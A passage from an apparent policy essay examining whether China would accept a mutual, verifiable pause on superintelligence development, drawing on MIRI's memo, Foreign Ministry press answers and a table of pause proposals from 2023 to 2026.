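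MIRI's update came a month after the Foreign Ministry's two answers but omits both the remark about threat narratives, which would have weakened the memo, and the next day's call for safeguards, which would have strengthened it. The memo also leaves out the Chinese signatures on the 2025 superintelligence statement, which is much closer to MIRI's own proposal than most of what the memo quotes.

Read narrowly, the MIRI memo claims that China is willing to engage, and Chinese leaders have asked for international rules often enough to support that. A treaty to halt superintelligence would need partners who accept the danger and are prepared to negotiate, and China meets both conditions, at least in words. This does not mean Beijing has accepted a halt, and MIRI does not claim that it has.

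### Did anyone offer China a mutual slowdown?

| Call | Made by | Terms for China | Official Chinese answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A non-profit | A verifiable halt by "all key actors" | None |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | The same non-profit | A prohibition for everyone | Apparently none |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Staff of American AI companies | Left to an international effort | Apparently none |
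| Essay of September 2026 | The head of Anthropic | Tighter limits on chips | Criticism, then general support for safeguards |
| Remarks reported in December 2026 | The head of Anthropic | Part in a global, verifiable pause | Neither yes nor no |

None of these calls came from a government, so none was an offer China could have accepted. The September 2026 essay also did not call for a mutual slowdown.

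China's refusal of a one-sided appeal reveals little about whether it was willing to slow down. Suppose one Chinese government would most like both countries to slow down, and another would most like to carry on while the United States slows down. Both would consider slowing down alone the worst outcome, so both would reject any plan that restrains China without reliably restraining the United States. An observer could tell them apart only if Washington made a binding offer that inspectors could check, which the first would accept and the second would refuse or cheat on.

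Washington made no such offer. Chen, citing Reuters, writes that Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's essay appeared. Trump said that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. After the September summit, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a post, quoted by Stan, warning against "a globalist scheme of control" for AI.

China came closest to facing the question at a press conference in Beijing on 8 December 2026. A Bloomberg reporter told the Foreign Ministry that Amodei opposed a pause by American companies alone, but thought everyone should act if a truly global and verifiable pause could include China. The reporter asked whether China agreed to slow AI down through such cooperation. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that she had noted the remarks. According to 第一财经's *中方是否支持各国协作讨论暂停AI开发的有关机制？* (2026), she then repeated that regulation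 must neither go too far nor fall short, and that safeguards against loss of control had to improve promptly. She said China supported "in-depth exchanges" on AI safety at the United Nations and elsewhere, and a global framework based on broad consensus.

Mao's answer was mostly stock phrases, some of them nearly identical to Guo's in September. She did not say yes, but that means little, because a spokeswoman does not announce a new arms control policy in reply to a journalist. It is slightly more interesting that she did not say no. Mao was asked about a plan that included China and attacked nobody, whereas Guo had attacked threat narratives when asked about a plan aimed at China. The friendlier mood after Shenzhen may explain the difference. But the ministry was evidently not embarrassed by the subject, and the state-run Global Times put the reporter's question in its headline, *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？*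 (张, 2026).

At least one researcher at a Chinese company has described the same trap that many Americans do. Liu Shengyu, who works on low-level software at DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that if he slacked off or sabotaged his company's training, other companies' models would still advance and end his career. He said he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). One viral post is weak evidence of what Chinese developers think, but someone with these views might welcome a slowdown that bound everybody and would reject one that left Anthropic ahead.

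Verifying a slowdown would be a problem for both governments. Inspectors would probably have to count chips and visit data centres, and China might not want to reveal how many chips it had obtained despite the export controls. American companies would not want Chinese inspectors near their models.

Beijing could have proposed a slowdown itself, so the absence of an American offer does not fully excuse it. China has asked the other nuclear powers for decades to promise never to use nuclear weapons first, so its diplomats know how to propose mutual restraint to a stronger rival that is likely to refuse. China would have lost little by making such a proposal on AI, and it would have embarrassed Washington. It could have done so at the United Nations, through the Global AI Governance Initiative or, from July 2026, through its own organisation in Shanghai. Chinese officials used all three to ask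 for wider access to AI and common rules, but never for a slower pace.
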